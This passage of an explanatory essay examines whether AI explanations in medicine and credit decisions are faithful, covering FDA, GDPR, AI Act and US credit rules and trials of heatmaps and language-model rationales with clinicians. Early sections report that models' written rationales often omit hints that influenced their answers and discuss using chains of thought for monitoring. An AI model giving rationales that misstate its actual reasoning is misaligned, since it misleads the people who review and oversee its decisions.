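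Šekrst and Geld propose that such tools print claims about what the state is about and claims about what it does in separate fields, and mark the latter as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervention. They would also report the error rate for claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the process, and a vendor could make these changes today. Given the figures for Opus 4.6, a reviewer who reads that the model "is ignoring the radiologist's note" should initially assume that specific claims of this kind are wrong more often than right.

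### Using a written rationale as evidence

An explanation can be worth investigating even if it is unreliable. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, well before there was any sign of that in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they confirmed their suspicion when they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

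Ordinary rationales can work in the same way. If the clinic's model writes that it relied on a consultant's opinion, a reviewer can delete the opinion and rerun the notes, without having to try every line. If the rationale doesn't mention an opinion, though, the reviewer can't conclude that no opinion influenced the answer, because the hint tests found many cases where the model didn't mention a hint that had influenced it. A chain of thought is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for ruling it out. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue on similar grounds that imperfect reasoning text can still be very informative for people who monitor models.

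Sometimes a product can be built so that the written steps must carry the calculation. Lyu and colleagues did this by having a language model translate each question into a program, which ordinary software then ran to get the answer. For the chest clinic, the model would read the notes and write

```
S = 1
O = 1
score = 0.1 + 0.5*S + 0.2*O
alert = score >= 0.5
```

The alert comes only from these lines, so a reviewer can trace and edit them like any other code. Lyu and colleagues' approach suits problems with a definite structure, and Young notes that it doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. It also doesn't explain the model's translation into code. If the model writes S = 1 for a patient who went to the fixed scanner, the code won't show why, but anyone who compares it with the patient's record can spot the mistake.

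## What regulators and courts ask an explanation to show

Regulators decide whether a medical product may go on sale, and courts hear complaints from people affected by a program's decisions. Both may ask how a program reached its results, but for different purposes. For some of their work, they can rely on tests of the program's performance instead of an explanation.

### Four uses for the mechanism

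One use of a true explanation is to predict failures that the test data did not contain. Program A makes no errors on the chest clinic's records, so a regulator who believes the vendor's explanation about low oxygen has no reason to ask what will happen when the portable scanner breaks.

Better test data could expose the problem without any explanation. At a second hospital, 50 of 200 patients with low oxygen might have had fixed scans. Program A would miss all 50, and the regulator could refuse approval without knowing why it missed them. But somebody has to think of testing at such a hospital, and a random sample may miss rare dangerous cases. If a fault affects one patient in 1,000, a sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of including no affected patients (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

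Regulators also have to judge whether an update changes a product's behaviour. They can run the old and new versions on the same patients, but this answers the question only for those patients. If an update replaced program A with program C, four test cases would be enough, because the two programs give the same score for every combination of inputs. If it replaced A with B, which swaps the weights, a comparison on the clinic's records would also find no difference. Describing both versions as "alerting on low oxygen" would then discourage the regulator from looking further, whereas a true description of the swapped weights would show which patients to test.

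After an accident, performance figures can show that a product fails more often than expected, but not what went wrong for a particular patient. A false explanation can do more harm than none, as when the Therac-25's maker blamed a microswitch. Suppose program A raises no alert for a patient with low oxygen and a fixed scan, and the vendor wrongly blames a faulty oxygen sensor. The hospital replaces the sensor, but the program still misses the next such patient.

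People who contest a decision need to know what to dispute. Suppose a lender's program gives every applicant 20 points, adds 40 for at least five years at the current address and 20 for an income above €2,000 a month, and accepts anyone with 60. One woman gets 20 points, and her refusal letter gives only her income as the reason. She proves that the lender recorded her income wrongly, but the correction raises her score only to 40, and she is refused again. If the letter had also mentioned her time at her address, she could have checked that record or objected to the rule. Knowing that the program is right about 95% of applicants wouldn't help her find out whether it is right about her.

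### The FDA's fourth criterion

In the United States, what a vendor explains can help determine whether the FDA regulates its medical software. In 2016 Congress changed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. The law sets four criteria for this exclusion, and the FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets them.

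| Criterion | What the software must do | Would the chest clinic's program A meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyse medical images, signals from tests or sensors, or patterns of repeated measurements | Perhaps, if it uses a single oxygen reading and only the type of scanner |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information | Doubtful, because of the scanner |
| 3 | Support a professional's decision without giving a specific output or directive | Probably not, because it raises an alert |
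| 4 | Let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | No, if the alert calls for urgent action |

The doubt about the second criterion comes from the FDA's view of what counts as medical information. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation of the guidance, explains that well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance to patient care. Oxygen saturation meets this requirement, but the identity of the machine that took the X-ray hardly does.

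Software that fails any of the criteria remains a device that the FDA can regulate. The fourth criterion is therefore a condition for exemption from device regulation, not a general duty to explain. A vendor who cannot meet it may still sell the product by complying with the rules for devices.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the vendor state the software's purpose and its intended users and patients, and list the inputs and how to obtain them. The vendor should also explain in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, summarising the general approach (which could include the "logic or methods relied upon"), the data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and flag missing or unexpected inputs. The FDA expects this even for complex or proprietary software, but it accepts other approaches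 that let the professional review the basis for the software's recommendations.

In one of the FDA's examples, software that uses age and average daily steps to list follow-up options for patients with chronic lung disease passes. It identifies both inputs, summarises how the algorithm analyses them, compares the patient with similar people in its database, and warns about days with missing step counts. In another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails. Its vendor says it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, show that the development and validation data were independent, or tell the professional which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

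The FDA regulates software for urgent decisions as a device even if it comes with a good explanation, because the agency doubts that a professional would have time to review the explanation. Faruq and Deoras give the example of a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements against this program, but it would regulate one that used the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours, even if both came with the same explanation. The FDA's examples of devices also include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings and alerts staff when a patient deteriorates, which is similar to the chest clinic's program.

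The fourth criterion is less clear about whether an explanation must be faithful, because the "basis" of a recommendation can mean the procedure that produced it or the medical grounds for accepting it. The two are the same when software applies a published guideline. In the FDA's example of software for kidney disease, the professional sees how the patient's information matches the guideline's criteria and can also read the guideline.

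When a model has learned its own rules, a doctor can have a justification for following its recommendation even if the vendor's explanation of it is false. Suppose a vendor adapts program A to suggest non-urgent follow-up. The vendor lists scanner type and oxygen as inputs, supplies its validation studies, and wrongly names low oxygen as the key variable. A doctor can still look at the patient's oxygen and decide independently whether follow-up makes sense. The FDA evidently expects the vendor's account to be true, and the list of inputs might alert a careful doctor to the scanner. But the only test the FDA suggests for this criterion in its guidance is usability testing, which would show whether doctors understand the claim, not whether it is true.

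### Software that the FDA regulates as a device

The guidance leaves device requirements to other rules, which vary with the device's type and risk. Most AI devices reach the US market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Makers of new kinds of device and of the highest-risk devices must provide evidence of safety and effectiveness without such a comparison. Performance tests are central to the evidence for AI products on all of these routes.

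The federal regulation for software that triages radiological images requires the maker to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, major components and limitations in detail, and to test its performance by a method fixed in advance. The FDA therefore learns more about the design than a doctor needs to under the fourth criterion. But a correct description of the components may not explain a particular result. A maker can accurately state that an image network feeds a classifier, which feeds an alert, without knowing why the network flagged a particular scan.

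US law also lets a maker get certain updates approved in advance. The maker describes the planned changes, their risks and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry it out without a new application for each change. This works well only when the tests cover the patients whom the changes could affect.

In 2024, the FDA, the UK regulator and Health Canada published joint transparency principles for machine learning devices. The regulators ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. They thus recognise that the logic is useful but accept that a maker may be unable to supply it.

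### The British workshop and OncoFlow

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme that uses real products to explore regulatory problems. In March 2025 it held an online workshop on explainability with people from the health service, industry, universities and government. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports what they discussed but is not a formal policy position.

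Participants thought that regulators who don't understand how an algorithm works are less able to predict its failures. They also expected transparent systems to make it easier to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. They considered explanations of a model's behaviour across all its predictions useful to regulators, and explanations of single results more relevant to clinicians. That division makes sense when a regulator is deciding whether to approve a product, but an official investigating a missed alert has to explain a single result, probably in more detail than any clinician would want.

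The workshop's main example was OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts information about the patient, and another matches the patient to treatments using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. The system combines language models with fixed rules for extracting data. Participants considered several ways of explaining it.

The OncoFlow team had prepared a written statement of how the system works. Such a statement describes the design. It can accurately describe how the system matches patients to guidelines, but this won't help a doctor whose patient got the wrong suggestion because the first model extracted the wrong tumour stage. To find that error, someone has to compare the extracted information with the patient's record.

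Another was a flowchart of the steps from a patient's information to the recommendation. Participants wanted it to show which data sources were missing, and some worried that the system would lack information about a patient's social circumstances or preferences. A reviewer would also need to know where the steps came from, because a chart of steps the software recorded during the run is a readable version of the trace, while one a language model composed afterwards is a rationale that still needs testing.

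The third was a SHAP chart showing how the wording of clinical reports affected what the system extracted from them. The chart doesn't explain how the other model chose a treatment. Participants noted that methods such as SHAP and LIME rely on models that themselves need explaining. They suggested comparing the results of several methods with one another and with what clinicians find plausible. Agreement between methods gives an explanation some support if the methods don't share the same assumptions, but agreement with clinicians doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

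The MHRA also summarises BS/AAMI 34971:2023, which applies the international standard for managing medical device risks to machine learning. It defines explainability as a system's ability to present the important factors in a decision in a way that people can understand. Where possible, the explanation should include how much weight the system gives each factor. If the system is too opaque for a full explanation, the maker should provide a justification and appropriate measures to reduce the risk.

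This is a sensible way to handle products that nobody can fully explain, as long as the mitigation works without the missing knowledge. At the chest clinic, staff could check every patient's oxygen whether or not program A raised an alert, which would protect patients with low oxygen even if nobody knew that the program depended on the scanner. A backup plan for the day the portable scanner breaks would be cheaper, but the clinic would only think of it if somebody knew about that dependence.

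### A refusal over ten euros a month

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what a company has to tell someone about an automated decision. The CJEU's *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025) concerns an Austrian customer identified as CK. A mobile phone company refused CK a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

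The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK a score and said it had combined some of CK's sociodemographic data to get it, but argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The company supplied nothing more, and CK asked another court, in Vienna, to enforce the decision.

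The Vienna court saw signs that even the information CK had received was false. The score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK indicated very good credit, but the real assessment was apparently that CK could not afford €10 a month. Even a full explanation of that score would not have explained the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated for other people by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

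According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied". The person has to be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If there was a real assessment that differed from the score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it reached that assessment.

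So neither a plausible rationale nor a bare trace is enough. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The imaginary lender could tell its applicant, "With five years at your address we would have accepted you, but a higher income alone would not have changed the result." This explanation is short, and anyone who can rerun the program can test it.

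Such an explanation only has to be right about the program's outputs, although the CJEU speaks of a right to an explanation of the mechanism behind the decision. The lender's statement would be equally true if its program looked up scores in a table, as program C does. Being right about outputs is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to dispute.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK was entitled to enough detail to check the explanation against the facts. The CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list, and it left open how CK could check the explanation. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

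The right applies to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An alert that a nurse assesses before acting would usually fall outside it. In 2023, however, the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limitations and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" leave room for opaque systems that provide no such information.

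Article 86 gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a human made the final decision.

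An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties, most of which would have applied from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products under EU safety law. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. Article 13 will therefore apply to credit scoring about eight months before it applies to medical devices.

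It is unclear whether anybody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk are in Chapter III.

Article 86 may also add little, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Right to explanation* concludes that the GDPR leaves it limited scope. Most medical devices will fall outside it too, because they count as high-risk under product safety law rather than Annex III. Systems for triaging emergency patients are an exception, since the annex lists them.

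### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. This duty comes from the statute and applies to lenders that use AI, whatever guidance on AI regulators issue or withdraw.

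Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. By the same standard, a vendor of program A would have to name the portable scanner. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can just list "length of residence" as a reason.

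The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or it may compare the applicant with people who only just passed. These methods can give different reasons for the imaginary lender's applicant, who got no points for either address or income.

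| Comparison group | Average points for address | Average points for income | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, if 20% have the long residence and 90% the higher income | 8 | 18 | Income |
| Applicants who scored exactly 60 | 40 | 0 | Address |

A letter based on the first method would list income first, although a higher income alone would not have got her accepted. One based on the second would name only her address. Both letters would accurately name factors in the score, but only the second would identify the factor that made the difference. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal would do better with the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, in which the lender says what would have changed the result.

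### Whether officials need an exact account

Regulatory rules require less than an exact account of how software works, and their requirements differ.

| Rule | Truth about the procedure | Intelligibility | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Inputs, general approach and key variables | Plain language for the professional | Validation results, alongside the explanation |
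| FDA's rule for radiological triage | Inputs, outputs, components and limitations | Enough for expert review | Required, and central to approval |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Important factors, with weights where possible | Suited to the audience | Can support the justification for an opaque system |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Procedure and principles actually applied | Concise and easy to understand | No substitute |
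| AI Act, Article 13 | Information to help explain outputs, where applicable | Users can interpret the output | Accuracy and limitations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Clear and meaningful | No substitute |
| US credit rules | Principal factors actually scored | Specific reasons | No substitute |

The claim is too strong when applied to product approval. A regulator can reasonably accept an opaque program that does well in varied hospitals, if somebody monitors it and the hospitals can cope when it fails. The regulator may lose some ability to foresee failures, but refusing every such product would deny patients the ones that work. Performance tests are weakest when conditions change in ways nobody thought to test, so an account of the mechanism is most useful when such changes are likely and errors are hard to reverse.

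The claim is closer to the truth for a contested decision or an accident, if "exact" means true at a stated level of detail. The applicant needs a correct statement about her own case, which no accuracy figure can replace, but she does not need the lender's code. Accident investigators need more, because they have to find the step that failed and make sure the repair changes it.

However, none of these rules routinely requires an independent person to test whether each explanation is true. CK had reason to suspect a false explanation only because the good score was inconsistent with the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent a low score and blamed the wrong factor, CK would probably not have noticed.

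Officials are in a better position to check, because the GDPR lets data protection authorities demand the information they need for their work, including details that the company keeps from the public. The expert's list contains most of what an authority needs to recompute the score, though it would have been a poor explanation for CK. An authority without the formula could still have the company rerun the assessment under supervision, changing the item of CK's data that the explanation gives as the reason for the refusal, and see whether CK is then accepted.

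## Whether clinicians need the mechanism to use the software safely

Clinicians often have only minutes to decide whether to act on one patient's result. Nobody can trace the software's execution at the bedside, but clinicians do ask for reasons. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that health professionals mostly wanted explanations of individual cases, such as heatmaps or the features that mattered most. In one of those studies, clinicians rated the reasoning behind a diagnosis as very important, particularly when the program's diagnosis differed from their own.

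### The case for need

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes three problems that clinicians are said to face when they cannot follow a program's reasoning. Clinicians may not be justified in accepting its results, they cannot tell whether a result rests on bias or an irrelevant feature, and they have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it.

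A false rationale makes this worse. Suppose a doctor at the chest clinic examines a breathless patient whose oxygen saturation reads 89%. The patient had a scan on the fixed machine, and program A has raised no alert. Without an explanation, the doctor would know only that her assessment conflicts with the program's output. If she believes that alerts are "due to low oxygen", she will assume that the program took the reading into account, and she may start to doubt the sensor. She has no reason to suspect the scanner, because the vendor has given her a plausible medical reason. If the patient later asks why nobody acted sooner, she will unknowingly give a false answer.

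Staff may also ignore a correct program if it gives no reasons. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) discusses software that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of survival, and dispatchers recognise only about 75% of cases. In a retrospective study, the software recognised more cases than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, having the software did not help dispatchers recognise significantly more cases. They rarely acted adequately on its alerts, although they knew how well it performed.

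The software did not show which part of a call triggered an alert, and Amann and colleagues think this may have made dispatchers trust it less. They also mention its many false alarms. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of the calls, so even a good program will often be wrong when it raises an alert. Explaining the false alarms would not reduce their number.

### Heatmaps and biased software

If explanations help clinicians notice that a program relies on something irrelevant, they should be most useful when the program is biased. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart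 failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy of 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
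| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have no effect or a moderate benefit, but they are unlikely to undo the harm.

One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as these patients' low bone density. This was a clue to the fault, but to use it, a clinician would have had to work out from a bright patch over bone that the model was responding to age. A sentence such as "the prediction would be low if this patient were 70" would have been much easier to understand, though the experiment did not test one.

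### A gain of 4.7 points

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for heatmaps. In the study, 113 US radiologists judged whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All of them saw a score from an AI program, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on images with lesions and on images without, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap added.

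Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from the healthy images, where the share that radiologists judged correctly rose from about 68% to about 77%. This matters because false alarms lead to unnecessary scans. But the heatmaps did not help radiologists catch the program's mistakes. Those with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without. The program's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 images, so this difference may be due to chance.

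The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 48 workers who inspected circuit boards at a Siemens factory. Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, and workers who saw them overruled more of the program's wrong predictions. Senoner and colleagues conclude that experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow the program when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, but the radiologists with heatmaps were not more likely to overrule its wrong predictions.

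In other studies, most of the benefit came from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimating gestational age made smaller errors when they saw a model's predictions, but adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or how much they said they trusted it.

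### Rationales written by language models

A written rationale is easier to understand than a heatmap, and it can also be more persuasive. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with an AI suggestion that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the case, the suggestion came with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation or both. Written explanations alone led participants to rely too much on the AI. Adding a heatmap reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format.

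Radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, a medically correct explanation made participants more likely to accept it, while an explanation full of errors helped them see that something was wrong. Kayser and colleagues point out that medical correctness is separate from faithfulness, because it concerns the X-ray and not the program.

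*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, April 2026) reports a trial in which 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each. The trial randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought had accuracy 12.2 points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis alone, and 9.7 points higher than those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses.

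Spitzer and colleagues think the written steps helped radiologists to evaluate the advice critically, but their other results only partly support this. GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The written steps kept their advantage when the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically. But they had no significant effect in the cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were either all right or all wrong across the formats. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

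Radiologists accepted about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw a chain of thought and between 25% and 31% when they saw a diagnosis alone, so the reasoning did not make them better at rejecting errors. They also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained mistakes (94.0%) as when it did not (90.8%). If they had been checking the steps, the mistakes should have made them more hesitant. The list of five diagnoses was worse than either, and radiologists who saw it usually accepted the top diagnosis even when it was wrong.

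*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* also found that showing physicians the chain of thought did not reduce the effect of a biased answer, although its estimates are very imprecise.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

Many newer products cite medical sources to support their answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built such a system, CORA, and tested it with 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

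The physicians' decisions depended heavily on the citations. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. In the other 15, the physicians switched to a wrong answer even though they had committed to their own beforehand and had read the passages.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Difficult questions may have produced both more convincing passages and less confident physicians. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the overall improvement may have come from reconsidering alone. Still, citations are supposed to help readers check an answer, and here physicians were less likely to resist errors when the citation seemed supportive.

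### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of looking carefully for information. It can lead a clinician to accept a wrong alert, or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. Knowing about this bias isn't enough to prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had received training in AI.

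An explanation can add to automation bias by giving people another reason to agree with the software without giving them a way to check it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of 240 people judging the prices of used cars. The AI combined separate assessments of each car's photographs and specifications. Participants who could see both assessments followed the AI more often when the two agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Written explanations also led people to follow the AI more, but didn't help them override it when it was wrong.

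To find out whether an explanation helps people to discriminate, researchers have to report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

| Experiment | Followed correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers, without and with heatmaps | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists, without and with heatmaps | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
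| Chanda and colleagues, without and with a citation that seemed supportive | 34.0% → 76.9% | 92.0% → 34.8% |

Chanda and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice could have changed a physician's answer from wrong to right or right to wrong. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with the others, though the direction of the changes is. Only the factory workers improved in both columns.

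An explanation that merely persuades can still raise accuracy if the program is usually right. For a yes-or-no decision, let p be the share of cases in which the program is right. Then

change in accuracy = p × (rise in following correct advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

For the radiologists, the two rises were 9.7 and 6.9 points, and the program was right on 90% of the images, so ordinary accuracy rose by 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9, or about 8 points. Balanced accuracy rose less because it gives more weight to the few images with lesions, where nothing changed. If the program were right on only 30% of the images and radiologists followed it just as readily, the same heatmaps would lower ordinary accuracy by about 2 points. A trial with an accurate program can therefore make explanations look protective even if they would do harm when the program fails.

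This partly explains why the experiments disagree. How accurate the AI is relative to its users also matters. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so almost anything that made them agree with it more would have helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI likewise improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

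Another difference is whether people can check what the explanation points to. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that being able to check predicts reliance better than the presence of an explanation does. A factory worker can usually see whether a component is missing from the area a heatmap highlights, but a radiologist looking at a highlighted patch of lung may be no surer than before. This difference would explain the opposite results in Senoner and colleagues' two experiments, though they did not test it.

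Automation bias does little damage when the program is seldom wrong. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assessments, and pathologists did worse by adopting its wrong answer in 12. Those 12 cases were 0.2% of all assessments but 10% of those the AI got wrong.

These experiments show that clinicians often fail to benefit from the explanations vendors currently supply, and that a convincing explanation can make errors harder to resist. They can't show how much clinicians would gain from a faithful explanation, because none of them randomly gave some clinicians a faithful explanation and others an unfaithful one. Clinicians may also reject an explanation because it seems medically odd. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision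 making*, several participants complained that the variables listed in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. A doctor might react to "portable scanner" in the same way.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Convincing theories about mechanisms have also led doctors to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful in trials. London concluded that careful testing of a program's accuracy matters more than an explanation of its results.

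Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave a more general version of the argument in 2021. They argued that people are justified in believing the results of a process that is usually right, even if they can't see how it works. Evidence of reliability can come from validating the program, testing it under varied conditions, examining its record of successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. They added that a reliable result doesn't by itself settle what a doctor should do for a patient.

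Breast screening shows how strong such evidence can be. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI support, which suggests that the AI-supported readers were not missing dangerous ones. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but it supports using the software in that screening programme even if no one can explain how it reads a mammogram.

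Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use paracetamol as their example of trust without understanding. Nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, yet people trust it because of the trials behind it and the institutions that oversee it. Babic and colleagues argue that a program deserves trust if it is reliable and justifiable, where "justifiable" roughly means that there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms. In their view, the normative reasons for a decision matter, but the process that produced it can remain unknown.

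They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without trying to find out what really motivated the judge. They also argue that understanding a program doesn't guarantee trusting it. If a simple, transparent program allocated donated organs fairly, except that it lowered a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, people who understood it would trust it less.

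The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* reports Melissa McCradden and Ian Stedman's view that a clinician can make a reasonable and legally defensible decision without an explanation of the software's particular prediction. Clinicians have always weighed several kinds of evidence alongside the patient's wishes, and a program's output is one more piece.

### How far software resembles a drug

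A trial of paracetamol remains informative for years because the tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a vendor can change a program overnight. Even an unchanged program can behave differently at a new hospital, because its results may depend on local habits such as which patients go to which scanner. Sánchez cites an independent evaluation in which a sepsis model that hospitals were already using had an AUC of only 0.63, when guessing would achieve 0.5.

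London could reply that the hospitals should have tested the model better, and that independent researchers exposed the problem by measuring the model's performance, without explaining its behaviour. This reply is sound but limited. Drugs are also given to patients who differ from those in the trials, and regulators respond by monitoring side effects. Applying the same approach to software would require much more testing than many products receive, including checks at each hospital and after each significant update.

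But nobody can repeat a trial of 106,000 women for every update, so somebody has to judge whether the old evidence still applies. Some knowledge of the mechanism helps with that, and doctors use similar knowledge about drugs. They don't fully know how paracetamol relieves pain, but they know how an overdose damages the liver, and the standard antidote works by countering that process. For program A, the equivalent of knowing how the drug can do harm would be knowing that the alert depends on the scanner.

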